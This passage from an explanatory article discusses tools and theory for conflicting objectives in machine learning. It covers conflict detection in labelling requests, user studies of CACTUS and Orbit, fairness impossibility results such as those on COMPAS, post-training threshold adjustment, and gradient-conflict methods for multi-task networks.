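A satisfiability solver is a program that either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that no such values exist. Here it would report that none exist. Many solvers can also return a small group of conditions that cannot all be true, such as y₇ = approve, y₈ = decline and y₇ = y₈. From that group, the bank can see which applicants are involved and that the choice of columns causes the conflict.

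If the bank takes applicant 4 out of the Similarity group and permits a column on which applicants 7 and 8 differ, the solver finds a solution in which the bank approves applicants 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 and declines 4 and 8. Applicant 6 can get either label. The solver doesn't flag the harmless overlaps, because the overlapping requests require the same labels. The same test would catch the three-request contradictions from the previous section, which comparing requests in pairs cannot find.

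The solver would not detect the conflict over applicant 5 unless the bank added a condition that specifies whether each row counts in the objective function. This requirement is also useful because it forces the bank to decide what it means by Ignore.

Software engineers already use tests of this kind on written requirements. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system in which a language model translates each requirement into logic and a solver checks whether the whole set is consistent. The solver also looks for redundant requirements and ones whose trigger can never occur. In a published specification for hemodialysis, VERIMED flagged 2 of the 64 requirements as redundant. A wrong translation would make the solver's answer unreliable, so VERIMED translates each requirement several times and checks whether the versions are logically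 equivalent. Persistent disagreement suggests that the original sentence is ambiguous. The requests in CACTUS come from a fixed list, so a programmer could write each translation once, without a language model.

Even a full satisfiability test treats every request as compulsory, while a bank might be content to get four of its five Critical applicants right. The test can also only establish that suitable labels exist for the listed applicants. It can't determine whether training will find a classifier that gives those labels and also does well on everyone else, because that depends on trade-offs.

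### What the user study measured

Das and Endert tested CACTUS with 14 master's and PhD students aged 22 to 36, who knew basic Python and had some experience of data analysis. The sessions took place online because of the COVID-19 pandemic and lasted 60 to 70 minutes. After a demonstration, participants practised on data about 5,000 films.

The first session used 25,000 San Francisco employment records and three objective functions that the researchers had written. Participants had six tasks, such as counting the rows that two objectives shared, finding the largest conflict among the three functions, resolving particular conflicts, and training models with different weights. In the second session, participants had eight minutes to improve a classifier using any of the tool's features. This session used the same county cancer data as the story about James but was a separate exercise.

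On average, participants took 2.4 minutes to report a conflict between two objectives and 5.1 minutes to find the largest conflict across the three functions. Resolving conflicts took 3.0 minutes for one pair and 5.0 minutes across all three functions. Thirteen of the 14 found the right conflicts. All 14 carried out the steps to resolve them, but CACTUS failed to record two people's changes because of either a bug or a slow connection.

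In the second session, the classifier started with a validation accuracy of 78.24%, and participants averaged 10.23 iterations. Two participants only changed weights, four only resolved conflicts, and eight did both. Eleven of the 14 chose one from an earlier iteration, rather than their latest, as their final objective function.

Participants rated the tool 6.04 out of 7 for ease of use and their mental workload at 2.11 out of 10. They rated the Venn diagram 5.32 out of 7 for usefulness in resolving conflicts, but the scatterplots only 3.11. One participant found it hard to know "whether to move left or right" when resolving a conflict, which is understandable because the researchers had written the lists and participants could not tell from the data which list was the mistake.

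The study is decent evidence that people can learn to read the display in an hour, but much weaker evidence that CACTUS helps them build better objective functions, mainly because nobody did the same tasks without it. Das and Endert explain that they knew of no similar system to compare it with. They describe the completion times as short relative to writing code, but did not time anyone writing code. A notebook would have been a reasonable comparison, and Das and colleagues had used one in their study of QUESTO. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) shows another possible comparison.

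The CACTUS researchers asked experts in law, ethics and psychology to fix clashing rules for either a healthcare robot or a forest-monitoring drone with help from a language model, and then to do the same for the other case without it. The unaided task gave the study a comparison, but because it always came second, practice could have made the language model look less useful than it was.

Another weakness of the study is that participants looked for conflicts in objective functions that the researchers had prepared, using a screen designed to show those conflicts. The study did not test whether people who write their own objective functions can recognise that two of their requests clash and decide which one they meant.

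The improvements in accuracy are also hard to interpret. Participants repeatedly trained models, checked their accuracy on one validation set and kept the version they liked best. Suppose ten classifiers are all truly 78% accurate. On 600 counties, the size of the validation set in the story about James, each measured accuracy would typically be off by about 1.7 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 80.6% on average. Errors on the same counties are partly shared, so the real effect would be smaller, but one of ten attempts could still easily beat the starting score by chance. Accuracy on a fresh test set would have shown whether the models had really improved, but Das and Endert do not report it.

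The pace suggests a good deal of trial and error too. Ten iterations in eight minutes leave about 47 seconds for each, including training.

Two of the reported figures don't fit a study of 14 people. Das and Endert report that 88.34% of participants improved on the starting classifier, but 12 of 14 would be 85.71% and 13 would be 92.86%. They also report an average of 10.23 iterations, which is impossible for 14 people if each completed a whole number. That average would fit 13 people with 133 iterations between them, so the researchers may have left someone out of the calculation. Neither error changes the overall result, but the 88.34% is not reliable as a success rate.

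Das and Endert acknowledge that real tasks would be more open-ended and take longer, that their datasets were of medium size, and that a different Auto-ML tool or different settings might have changed the results. Working remotely also made it harder to observe participants. They found that the record of past versions became hard to follow after many iterations, and that people who did not know the data well needed more help exploring it. The table shows conflicts between only two objectives at a time. The researchers tried showing more, but dropped the idea because selecting the right overlap in the Venn diagram could become hard.

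### Orbit: exploring trade-offs between objectives

CACTUS leaves trade-offs to the user. *Orbit* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on these trade-offs and presents a tool for people who design rankers, models that put items in order, such as the products on a shopping site. A ranker may have to balance clicks, purchases and relevance, but it produces only one order, so moving one product up moves others down.

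The researchers spent five months with a team of about 50 people working on commercial product rankers. Product managers often asked for improvements without knowing which objectives the ranker was already trained on, and turning a complaint into a model change typically took weeks of discussion. Engineers had to switch between dashboards, individual search results and notebooks to judge a change, so they tried only a few alternatives. Orbit puts the objectives, their weights, sample rankings and overall metrics on one screen and updates the results as the user edits the formula.

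In the paper's running example, a search for "30 quart coolers" returns too many coolers of other sizes. The formula is 3 × click + 2 × purchase + 0.2 × exact purchase + 0.3 × popular purchase. Click and purchase are estimated probabilities, and exact purchase counts the purchase probability again if the product exactly matches the search.

Some invented numbers show why the wrong coolers come first. Suppose a 30-quart cooler, the right size, has a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a purchase, a 54-quart cooler has chances of 12% and 5%, and the popularity term is zero for both. The 30-quart cooler scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.41, and the 54-quart cooler scores 0.36 + 0.10 = 0.46. If an engineer raises the weight on exact purchases from 0.2 to 1.5, the 30-quart cooler's score rises to 0.475 and it moves to the top.

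Orbit shows the old and new rankings side by side, with a chart of how much each objective contributes to a product's position. It also shows what the change makes worse. In the running example, the higher weight brings more exact matches into the top eight results, but across the dataset it lowers a metric that rewards putting likely purchases near the top.

The engineer then looks at the searches where that metric falls most. Many are broad or ambiguous, and people who make them often buy related products that don't match the words exactly. So relevance and purchases conflict strongly for those searches, but much less when the customer names a size. The engineer adds an objective that rewards exact matches only for searches that mention a quantity, and tries several versions before starting training. An engineer who knows where a conflict occurs can fix it there instead of changing a weight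 for every search.

#### The study of 12 practitioners

Yang and colleagues tested Orbit with 12 people who worked on product ranking at a large technology company. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Orbit and 25 minutes on another with a notebook, in varied order. The researchers made the comparison fairer by adding functions to the notebook for designing objectives and computing metrics. One task was the search for coolers, and the other involved poorly rated products in a search for a university hoodie. Participants explored possible changes and then wrote a reply to the person who had complained.

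| Average per participant | Orbit | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Different objective functions designed and evaluated | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| Of these, functions that added, removed or edited an objective | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Checks beyond the standard metrics and the given example | 12.4 | 0.6 |

With the notebook, participants mostly changed the set of objectives early on and then adjusted weights. With Orbit, they kept trying larger changes throughout the session. While thinking aloud, they mentioned trade-offs 28 times in total with Orbit and 15 times with the notebook. In a survey afterwards, 91% agreed that trade-offs were easy to understand with Orbit, compared with 50% for the notebook.

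Orbit had a smaller effect on what participants told other people. Yang and colleagues report that participants were 28.6% more likely to mention trade-offs in their written replies when they used Orbit. With 12 participants, that means nine people mentioned trade-offs instead of seven.

This is better evidence than the CACTUS study provides, because each participant worked with and without the tool. It shows that Orbit helps people try and check more alternatives in a fixed time. The researchers deliberately did not assess whether people choose better rankers with Orbit, because they believed there is no single correct way to rank the objectives. They also warn that some of the effect may have come from novelty, since the participants were new to Orbit, and that the results may not carry over to other tasks or companies.

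Orbit has no equivalent of the conflict parser. If two objectives contradict each other, the user has to notice that no version of the formula satisfies both. Yang and colleagues suggest that the same approach could help people balance safety, coherence and verbosity in language models, but did not test this. It would probably be harder, because a person can compare two lists of coolers at a glance but would have to read through two sets of long answers to compare them.

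### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Later tools let people state what they want in other ways. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes Active-MoSH, which uses bounds on the objectives. A hard bound is a level that an objective must reach, and a soft bound is one that the user would like it to reach. In the user study, participants tried four ways of giving feedback while choosing AI-generated magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour to match an editorial goal. Because the goal was given, researchers could judge whether participants' final choices met it, which was not possible in the CACTUS and Orbit studies. However, the task had only two objectives, and participants could see both by looking at the picture.

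Other researchers ask people to compare examples of behaviour, then check whether the weights rank those examples the same way. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, study this for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. An expert watches pairs of landings and picks the better one in each. The coefficient measures how often the reward ranks a pair in the same order as the expert, from 1 if the rankings match on every pair to −1 if they match on none. Researchers can compute it from recorded landings before doing any training with the new weights.

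An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), asked 11 practitioners to choose between finished reward functions, with or without this score. In the 2026 study, 11 practitioners set the weights themselves. Five saw the total reward that their weights gave to each landing, and six saw the coefficient as well. The researchers then trained a system on each person's final weights. On average, landers trained on weights from the group that saw the coefficient touched down on the target pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group (p = 0.042). The group that saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower, though they adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other group.

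The difference is large, but it comes from very few people. The standard error for the group of five was also 0.20, so one person's weights must have led to a successful landing nearly every time and the other four people's almost never. A second person with similar success would have doubled the group's average. The expert was also one of the researchers.

A coefficient below 1 has two possible explanations: the person has chosen poor weights, or no weights could agree with all the expert's answers. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a way to tell these apart by tracking every set of weights that fits the answers so far. Suppose a car's reward depends on journey time and cost, and someone prefers a trip that is 10 minutes faster but costs 4 euros more. A euro must then count for at most 2.5 times as much as a minute. If the same person rejects a trip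 that is 5 minutes faster but costs 15 euros more, a euro must count for at least a third as much as a minute. Any ratio between a third and 2.5 fits both answers. If they also accepted a trip that was 2 minutes faster but cost 10 euros more, the ratio would have to be 0.2 or less, and no weights would fit all three answers.

Shi and Knox avoid the third question. Their method always asks for a comparison on which the remaining weights disagree, so some of them fit either answer. They prove that this narrows the weights to a chosen precision with few questions, and they describe the result as free of conflicts. The recorded answers do not conflict, but this does not show that the person's preferences are consistent. The method would not detect that someone's preferences fit no weighted sum, and a careless answer would permanently rule out the right weights. Occasionally asking a question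 that earlier answers should have settled would catch some of these cases. The paper does not include a user study.

In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) test an assumption behind CACTUS, that the number of conflicting items indicates how serious a conflict is. They use language-model training data in which each prompt has two answers, each scored on several objectives. Their conflict rate is the share of answer pairs on which two objectives favour different answers. Unlike the overlap in CACTUS, it counts only items on which the objectives disagree. They computed this rate before training, then trained models that balanced helpfulness against a second objective at several weights.

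| Data | Second objective | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (scores from people) | Correctness | 2.7% | All |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 20.2% | Two of five |
| HelpSteer | Brevity | 77.4% | None |
| UltraFeedback (scores from GPT-4) | Truthfulness | 19.2% | None |

The conflict rate was a good guide to the outcome on HelpSteer but not on UltraFeedback, where all three second objectives had conflict rates below 20%, yet the models got worse on the second objective at every weight. This seems partly due to how Tsoi and Dönmez measured the outcome. The trained models wrote long, repetitive answers, which lowered their scores. When the researchers blocked the repetition, both scores on UltraFeedback rose by 0.10 to 0.15, while those on HelpSteer hardly moved. They trained each model only once, so it's unclear how much the results would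 vary between runs.

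## Fairness criteria that one classifier cannot meet together

The conflicts in the bank's lists came from requests about particular applicants. Fairness criteria can conflict even when every record is right, because the outcome is more common in some groups than in others. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and those above a chosen cutoff count as high risk.

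In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct, but they relied on different definitions of fairness.

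Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 people who received scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Four measures matter for the dispute:

- **Calibration.** Among people with the same score, the same share of each group reoffends.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV).** This is the share of high-risk people who do reoffend, called precision in the section on classifiers.
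- **False positive rate (FPR).** This is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the classifier flags as high risk.
- **False negative rate (FNR).** This is the share of people who do reoffend but whom the classifier misses.

Northpointe compared PPVs, which divide by the number of people flagged, while ProPublica compared false positive rates, which divide by the number of people who do not reoffend. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had similar PPVs for both groups at cutoffs of 4 or higher. But its error rates differed between the groups at every cutoff, including the cutoff of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

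### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

The base rate of a group, p, is the share of its members who reoffend. It links the other measures, as a count of people shows. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the classifier correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all the flags, so the number of false alarms is Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's formula:

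FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and a classifier has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both. With 1,000 people in each group, the formula leaves no choice about the false alarms:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
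| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Most of the difference in false positive rates that ProPublica found would therefore appear in any classifier that met Northpointe's standard and missed the same share of reoffenders in each group.

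Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer sentence to anyone with a high-risk score. If the extra time is ten months, the difference in error rates means that people in the first group who would never have reoffended serve 1.7 months more on average than their counterparts in the second. Some tools use a high-risk score to offer support instead of punishment, and there the same error rates could benefit the first group.

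Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated as probabilities within each group, so that 60% of people with a score of 0.6 reoffend. People who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who don't.

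A calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let y be the average score of people who reoffend and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate p, so py + (1 − p)x = p. This rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). In the group with a 50% base rate, x equals 1 − y, while in the group with a 30% base rate, it equals about 0.43 × (1 − y). The same x and y can fit both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the scores predict every outcome perfectly.

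The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, although such a score is useless. Chouldechova's formula has a slightly wider exception. A classifier with a PPV of 100% has no false positives in either group, so it could miss 30% of reoffenders in both groups and still satisfy all three of her criteria, although nobody predicts crime that well.

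A designer can therefore find this conflict before choosing or training a model, by counting the labels in each group. If the groups' base rates differ and the outcome isn't perfectly predictable, no classifier can achieve exact equality on all three measures.

The check depends on what the labels measure. Recidivism data usually record new arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Changing the data until the rates match doesn't solve this problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes hiring research in which resampling to equalise base rates seemed to achieve parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

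### Allowing small differences

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners usually accept a difference of a few percentage points between two groups' error rates, and that this makes many supposedly impossible combinations of fairness criteria possible. The formula shows how in the rows below. The base rates are still 50% and 30%, and the first number in each pair is for the first group.

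| PPV | FNR | FPR | Difference in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 30.0%, 12.9% | 17.1 points |
| 75%, 70% | 35%, 30% | 21.7%, 12.9% | 8.8 points |
| 75%, 70% | 65%, 60% | 11.7%, 7.3% | 4.3 points |
| 90%, 85% | 35%, 30% | 7.2%, 5.3% | 1.9 points |

Letting the PPV and FNR differ by five points halves the difference in false positive rates but doesn't bring it within five points. The third classifier brings it within five points by flagging few people, so it misses most reoffenders. The fourth does so by being much more accurate. Bell and colleagues also find that a classifier can more easily satisfy several criteria at once if it has a high PPV or selects only a small share of people, as when a school has few places on a tutoring programme.

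Researchers tested whether three fairness criteria can be nearly met together, using five datasets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and a US census survey. These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people, such as by sex or race. For each combination, a program looked for a set of people to select such that the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value each differed between groups by no more than five percentage points. It found such a set for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 combinations.

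The difference in base rates did not reliably predict whether a selection would work. On one Ukrainian exam, the rates were 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys, and no selection worked. On a US task about travel time, the rates ranged from 48.5% to 69.2% across racial groups, yet selections of 5% to 55% of people worked. This is partly because the formula uses the odds, p/(1 − p), rather than the base rate p. The highest odds were 2.7 times the lowest in the exam data and 2.4 times in the travel data, although the travel data had three times the difference in percentage points.

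This is good evidence that a suitable set of people to select often exists, but it doesn't show that training can find a model that selects it. The program used everyone's true outcome to choose the set. Bell and colleagues reason that if such a set exists, so does a model that selects it, since a model could look up each row of the table. But a model for new people has to work from their features. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) make the same objection in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*.

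Bell and colleagues derive a formula for the share of all possible pairs of false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) that meet the criteria for FPR, FNR and accuracy together. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by d, the share is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². A tolerance of 5 points and a difference of 20 points give 75%. This share includes classifiers no better than a coin flip, so it isn't the chance of finding a good one.

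Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that the criteria can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This is compatible with the results of Bell and colleagues, because the theorem describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero and doesn't rule out a tolerance of five points.

### Computing what is feasible

Jiang and Dobriban start with a trained score and find the region of true and false positive rate pairs it can achieve for each group. Each cutoff gives one pair, and choosing between cutoffs at random gives the pairs in between. A program then searches these regions for one pair per group, keeping the chosen fairness criteria within tolerance and losing as little accuracy as possible.

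They allowed groups to differ by at most five percentage points on each of four measures: the share of people flagged, the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the PPV. They tested this on COMPAS with two groups and on ACSIncome, a US census dataset about income, with five. Except for accuracy, the numbers below are the largest differences between groups, in percentage points. The last row is the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who turn out to be positive cases. It was not one of the four criteria.

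| | COMPAS, before | COMPAS, after | ACSIncome, before | ACSIncome, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 61% | 79% | 69% |
| Share flagged | 28 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| True positive rate | 27 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 19 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| PPV | 7 | 7 | 23 | 7 |
| False omission rate | 3 | 15 | 8 | 23 |

All four criteria can nearly hold at once on real data. The PPV difference stayed at 7 points, which the researchers count as a success because it is within two standard deviations of the target. But accuracy fell from 68% to 61%, which gives up roughly half of what the score added, since a classifier that flagged nobody would be right about 54% of the time in Chouldechova's version of the COMPAS data. Even a version that used the test data to choose its settings reached only 62% accuracy, which suggests that a better search would not help much without a better score.

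The false omission rate also got much worse while the other measures improved. When Jiang and Dobriban added it to the criteria, they often found no solution at a tolerance of five points. They then raised the tolerance to ten points and dropped two of the other criteria. Accuracy on ACSIncome fell from 78% to 57%, and the difference in false positive rates, which they no longer controlled, rose to 57 points.

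Benger and Ligett (2026) solve a related problem exactly in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. Even when scores are calibrated, a single cutoff usually gives groups different PPVs. Suppose everyone above the cutoff has a score of 0.6 or 0.8. If half of the flagged people in one group have the higher score, that group's PPV is 0.7. If a tenth do in another group, its PPV is 0.62, even though each score means the same in both groups.

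Their method finds every combination of PPV and false omission rate that a calibrated score can achieve in each group, then looks for those that all groups share. For a fixed share of people flagged, flagging from the highest score down, with a random draw among people at the borderline score, gives the highest PPV. Mixing in random decisions gives lower values. The method then picks the shared combination with the lowest loss or the one that comes closest to equal error rates.

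Some consequences follow from the base rates alone. If PPV is 0.7 and the false omission rate is 0.1 in both groups, the share of people flagged in a group with base rate p must be (p − 0.1)/(0.7 − 0.1). If the base rates are 50% and 30%, the classifier must flag 67% of the first group and 33% of the second. A court could calculate these shares before training a score and decide whether to accept the difference.

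*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a similar calculation for combining equal error rates with equal shares flagged. It adds the difference between groups in the share flagged to the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. This total can't be smaller than the difference in base rates multiplied by the classifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, using either group's rates. If the base rates are 50% and 30%, and the classifier flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of others, the minimum is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percentage points. Anyone can calculate this minimum from the label counts and the true and false positive rates they hope for, although the available features may not allow a classifier to reach it.

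The theorem in the title is more general. If the two groups' data differ at all, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite list will violate some criterion that isn't on it. Satisfying a checklist therefore doesn't prove that a model is fair, though the violated criterion may be one that nobody cares about. On COMPAS, the differences that remained after the two best-chosen criteria were too small to measure.

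### Showing people the achievable trade-offs

Somebody still has to choose among the feasible classifiers. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) points out that stakeholders may not know their preferences until they see how a system performs under different trade-offs. One reason is that people may agree with a principle but change their minds when they see how a classifier would satisfy it.

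Suppose that for the first group in the worked example, no available cutoff does better than flagging 70% of reoffenders and 30% of others. The only way to give the second group the same error rates without missing more reoffenders is to raise its false positive rate from 12.9% to 30%. The classifier would then wrongly flag 210 people in the second group instead of 90, and nobody in the first group would benefit. Some people who wanted equal error rates would still choose them, but others would change their minds.

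Matsui Smola and Smola found this pattern in data about COMPAS, income in California and income in the older Adult dataset. Requiring exactly equal error rates lowered the true positive rate minus the false positive rate only in the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

Gupta and colleagues studied classifiers that detect toxic posts. On a dataset of 24,783 tweets, the language model BERT was 90.4% accurate for white authors and 84.5% for African American authors, with each tweet's dialect used as a proxy for its author's race. They defined a fairness loss as the square of the difference between the two groups' prediction losses. They combined it with the ordinary loss using a weight α that runs from 0 (only the fairness loss counts) to 1 (only the ordinary loss counts).

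The usual way to compare values of α is to train a separate classifier for each. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a second network that generates classifier parameters for any α, so a user can explore the Pareto front and pick a point. Comparing five settings took about 260 minutes instead of 500, and each further setting took about 20 minutes instead of 100. Their fairness loss also reduced the accuracy difference by 0.9 points more than an earlier method did on the tweets, and by 1.5 points more on a larger set of online comments, with the same overall accuracy.

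The study shows that producing a menu of trade-offs is feasible, but it included no stakeholders, so it doesn't test whether seeing the menu changes what people want. Equal accuracy across dialects could also hide the treatment that a fairness measure should prevent. Annotators had marked 96% of the tweets in African American English as toxic, compared with 75% of the others, so a classifier that called every tweet in that dialect toxic would be 96% accurate for those authors, well above BERT's 84.5%. The researchers acknowledge the likely bias in these labels but do not correct it. A menu should show false positive rates as well as accuracy.

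Another option is to learn which criteria to prefer from users' complaints after release. In *A Theory of Learning with Competing Objectives and User Feedback*, Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues draw the criteria as points and connect any two that cannot hold together. Meeting one criterion violates those connected to it, and the resulting complaints show how harmful that is. Their algorithm tries a limited number of combinations and settles on one with low expected harm. They warn that a poor way of counting complaints would favour the users who complain most. For a score like COMPAS, waiting for complaints would also mean detaining people to find out whether the trade-off was acceptable.

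### In the loss or in the threshold

Gupta and colleagues put fairness into the training loss, while Jiang and Dobriban keep the trained score and change the decisions made from it. The same choice arises for any competing goal. The hospital in the first section could train on a loss that counts a missed tumour as much as 20 false alarms, or it could train on ordinary log loss to get good probabilities and then flag every scan with a tumour probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that threshold, the expected losses from the two mistakes are equal.

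*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found that training on real priorities, like the hospital's, worked worse than training without them. Deep neural networks diagnosed chest X-rays, and transformers, a newer kind of network, classified photographs from the CIFAR datasets. In most tests, one class counted 99 times as much as any other.

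They trained one set of models on the weighted loss and another on the unweighted loss. After training, they adjusted the second set's probabilities by multiplying each class's probability by its weight and rescaling so that the results summed to 1. They then compared both sets on the weighted loss and on a weighted score for the final labels, where higher is better. The numbers are averages over five runs.

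| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Label score, trained with weights | Label score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a lung opacity) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
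| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss than weighted training in every case, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. Its worst run was better than the best run of weighted training in every test except infiltration. A further X-ray test, which weighted each class by its rarity, gave the same result. The final labels improved less, and sometimes not at all, because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold.

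Autor and colleagues explain this by separating how a model learns to tell the classes apart from how it learns which answer to give under uncertainty. Weights of 99 to 1 lead the model to give the right answer under uncertainty, but they weaken its learning to tell the classes apart. Suppose the evidence in an X-ray supports a 10% chance of pneumonia. The best output under the weighted loss is then about 92%. If closer study of the image would raise the chance to 50%, the best output would be 99%. These outputs are so similar that learning the difference hardly lowers the loss, so training does little to teach it. With the unweighted loss, the best outputs would be 10% and 50%, and learning the difference would lower the loss substantially.

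The experiments support the result for these models more strongly than they support the explanation. Where the chance of pneumonia is already very low, the weighted loss rewards learning more strongly than the ordinary loss, so weighted training could work better on some problems. Most of the tests also used the same ratio of 99 to 1. Unweighted models need the adjustment, since without it they did worse than the weighted ones.

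Adjusting decisions after training also prevents the competing goal from interfering with training, because the loss contains only one objective. People can then change the threshold in seconds when they see its effects. But the method suits only goals about how to act on a probability. Autor and colleagues leave fairness out of their analysis, though they note that earlier research on fairness also favoured training without constraints and adjusting the decisions later. Those adjustments usually require a different rule for each group. If the law or an organisation's policy forbids using race or sex when making decisions, the designer may have to build the goal into training.

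## Neural networks trained on several losses

Adjusting decisions after training doesn't help when one neural network must learn several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street photograph and estimating how far away they are. The tasks share most of the network's parameters, so a training step that improves one task can make another worse. Many researchers look for these conflicts in individual training steps.

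### Gradients that oppose each other

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Suppose a network has two parameters and the first loss has the gradient (3, 1). Raising the first parameter by 0.01 raises this loss by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 raises it by about 0.01. Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers a loss by moving the parameters a short distance in the direction opposite to its gradient.

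Two losses conflict at a given point in training if the inner product of their gradients is negative. The inner product multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds the results. For example, if the gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 0.5), the inner product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −2.5, so the losses conflict. Researchers often divide the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients to get the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Here it is about −0.71, which means the angle between the gradients is about 135 degrees.

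The sum of the two losses has the gradient (2, 1.5). A downhill step of 0.01 times this gradient changes the parameters by (−0.02, −0.015). The first loss then changes by 3 × (−0.02) + 1 × (−0.015) = −0.075, and the second by (−1) × (−0.02) + 0.5 × (−0.015) = +0.0125. The total falls by 0.0625 even though the second loss rises.

Giving the second loss a weight of 3 would avoid this. The gradient of the sum would then be (0, 2.5), and a small step against it would lower both losses. Any weight between 2 and 4 would also work. Some small step always lowers both losses unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one gradient is zero.

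### Methods that look for such a step

In 2018, Sener and Koltun applied multiple-gradient descent to deep networks. At every step, this method chooses weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. In the example, the weights are about 0.23 and 0.77, and the resulting step lowers both losses by the same amount. When no small step can lower both, the combined gradient is zero and training stops.

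In 2020, Yu and colleagues proposed a simpler method, PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other. This turns (3, 1) into (1, 2) and (−1, 0.5) into (−0.25, 0.75). PCGrad then adds the results. The table compares the methods for a step of 0.01 times the combined gradient.

| Method | Combined gradient | Change in first loss | Change in second loss |
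|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1.5) | −0.075 | +0.0125 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (−0.08, 0.62) | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| PCGrad | (0.75, 2.75) | −0.050 | −0.006 |

Both methods need a separate gradient for each loss, which slows training. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that computing these gradients cut a translation model's training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5.

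They also found little benefit from the extra work. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language, using five specialised methods that included these two. They then trained models on ordinary weighted sums of the losses, using a range of weights. When French was paired with Chinese or German, every specialised method landed on the trade-off curve traced by the weighted sums. In most runs, the specialised methods barely changed their weights during training, so they behaved much like sums with fixed weights. A network with four times as many layers, which trained at about the same speed as the specialised methods, did better on both languages. Part of the trade-off therefore came from the small size of the original network.

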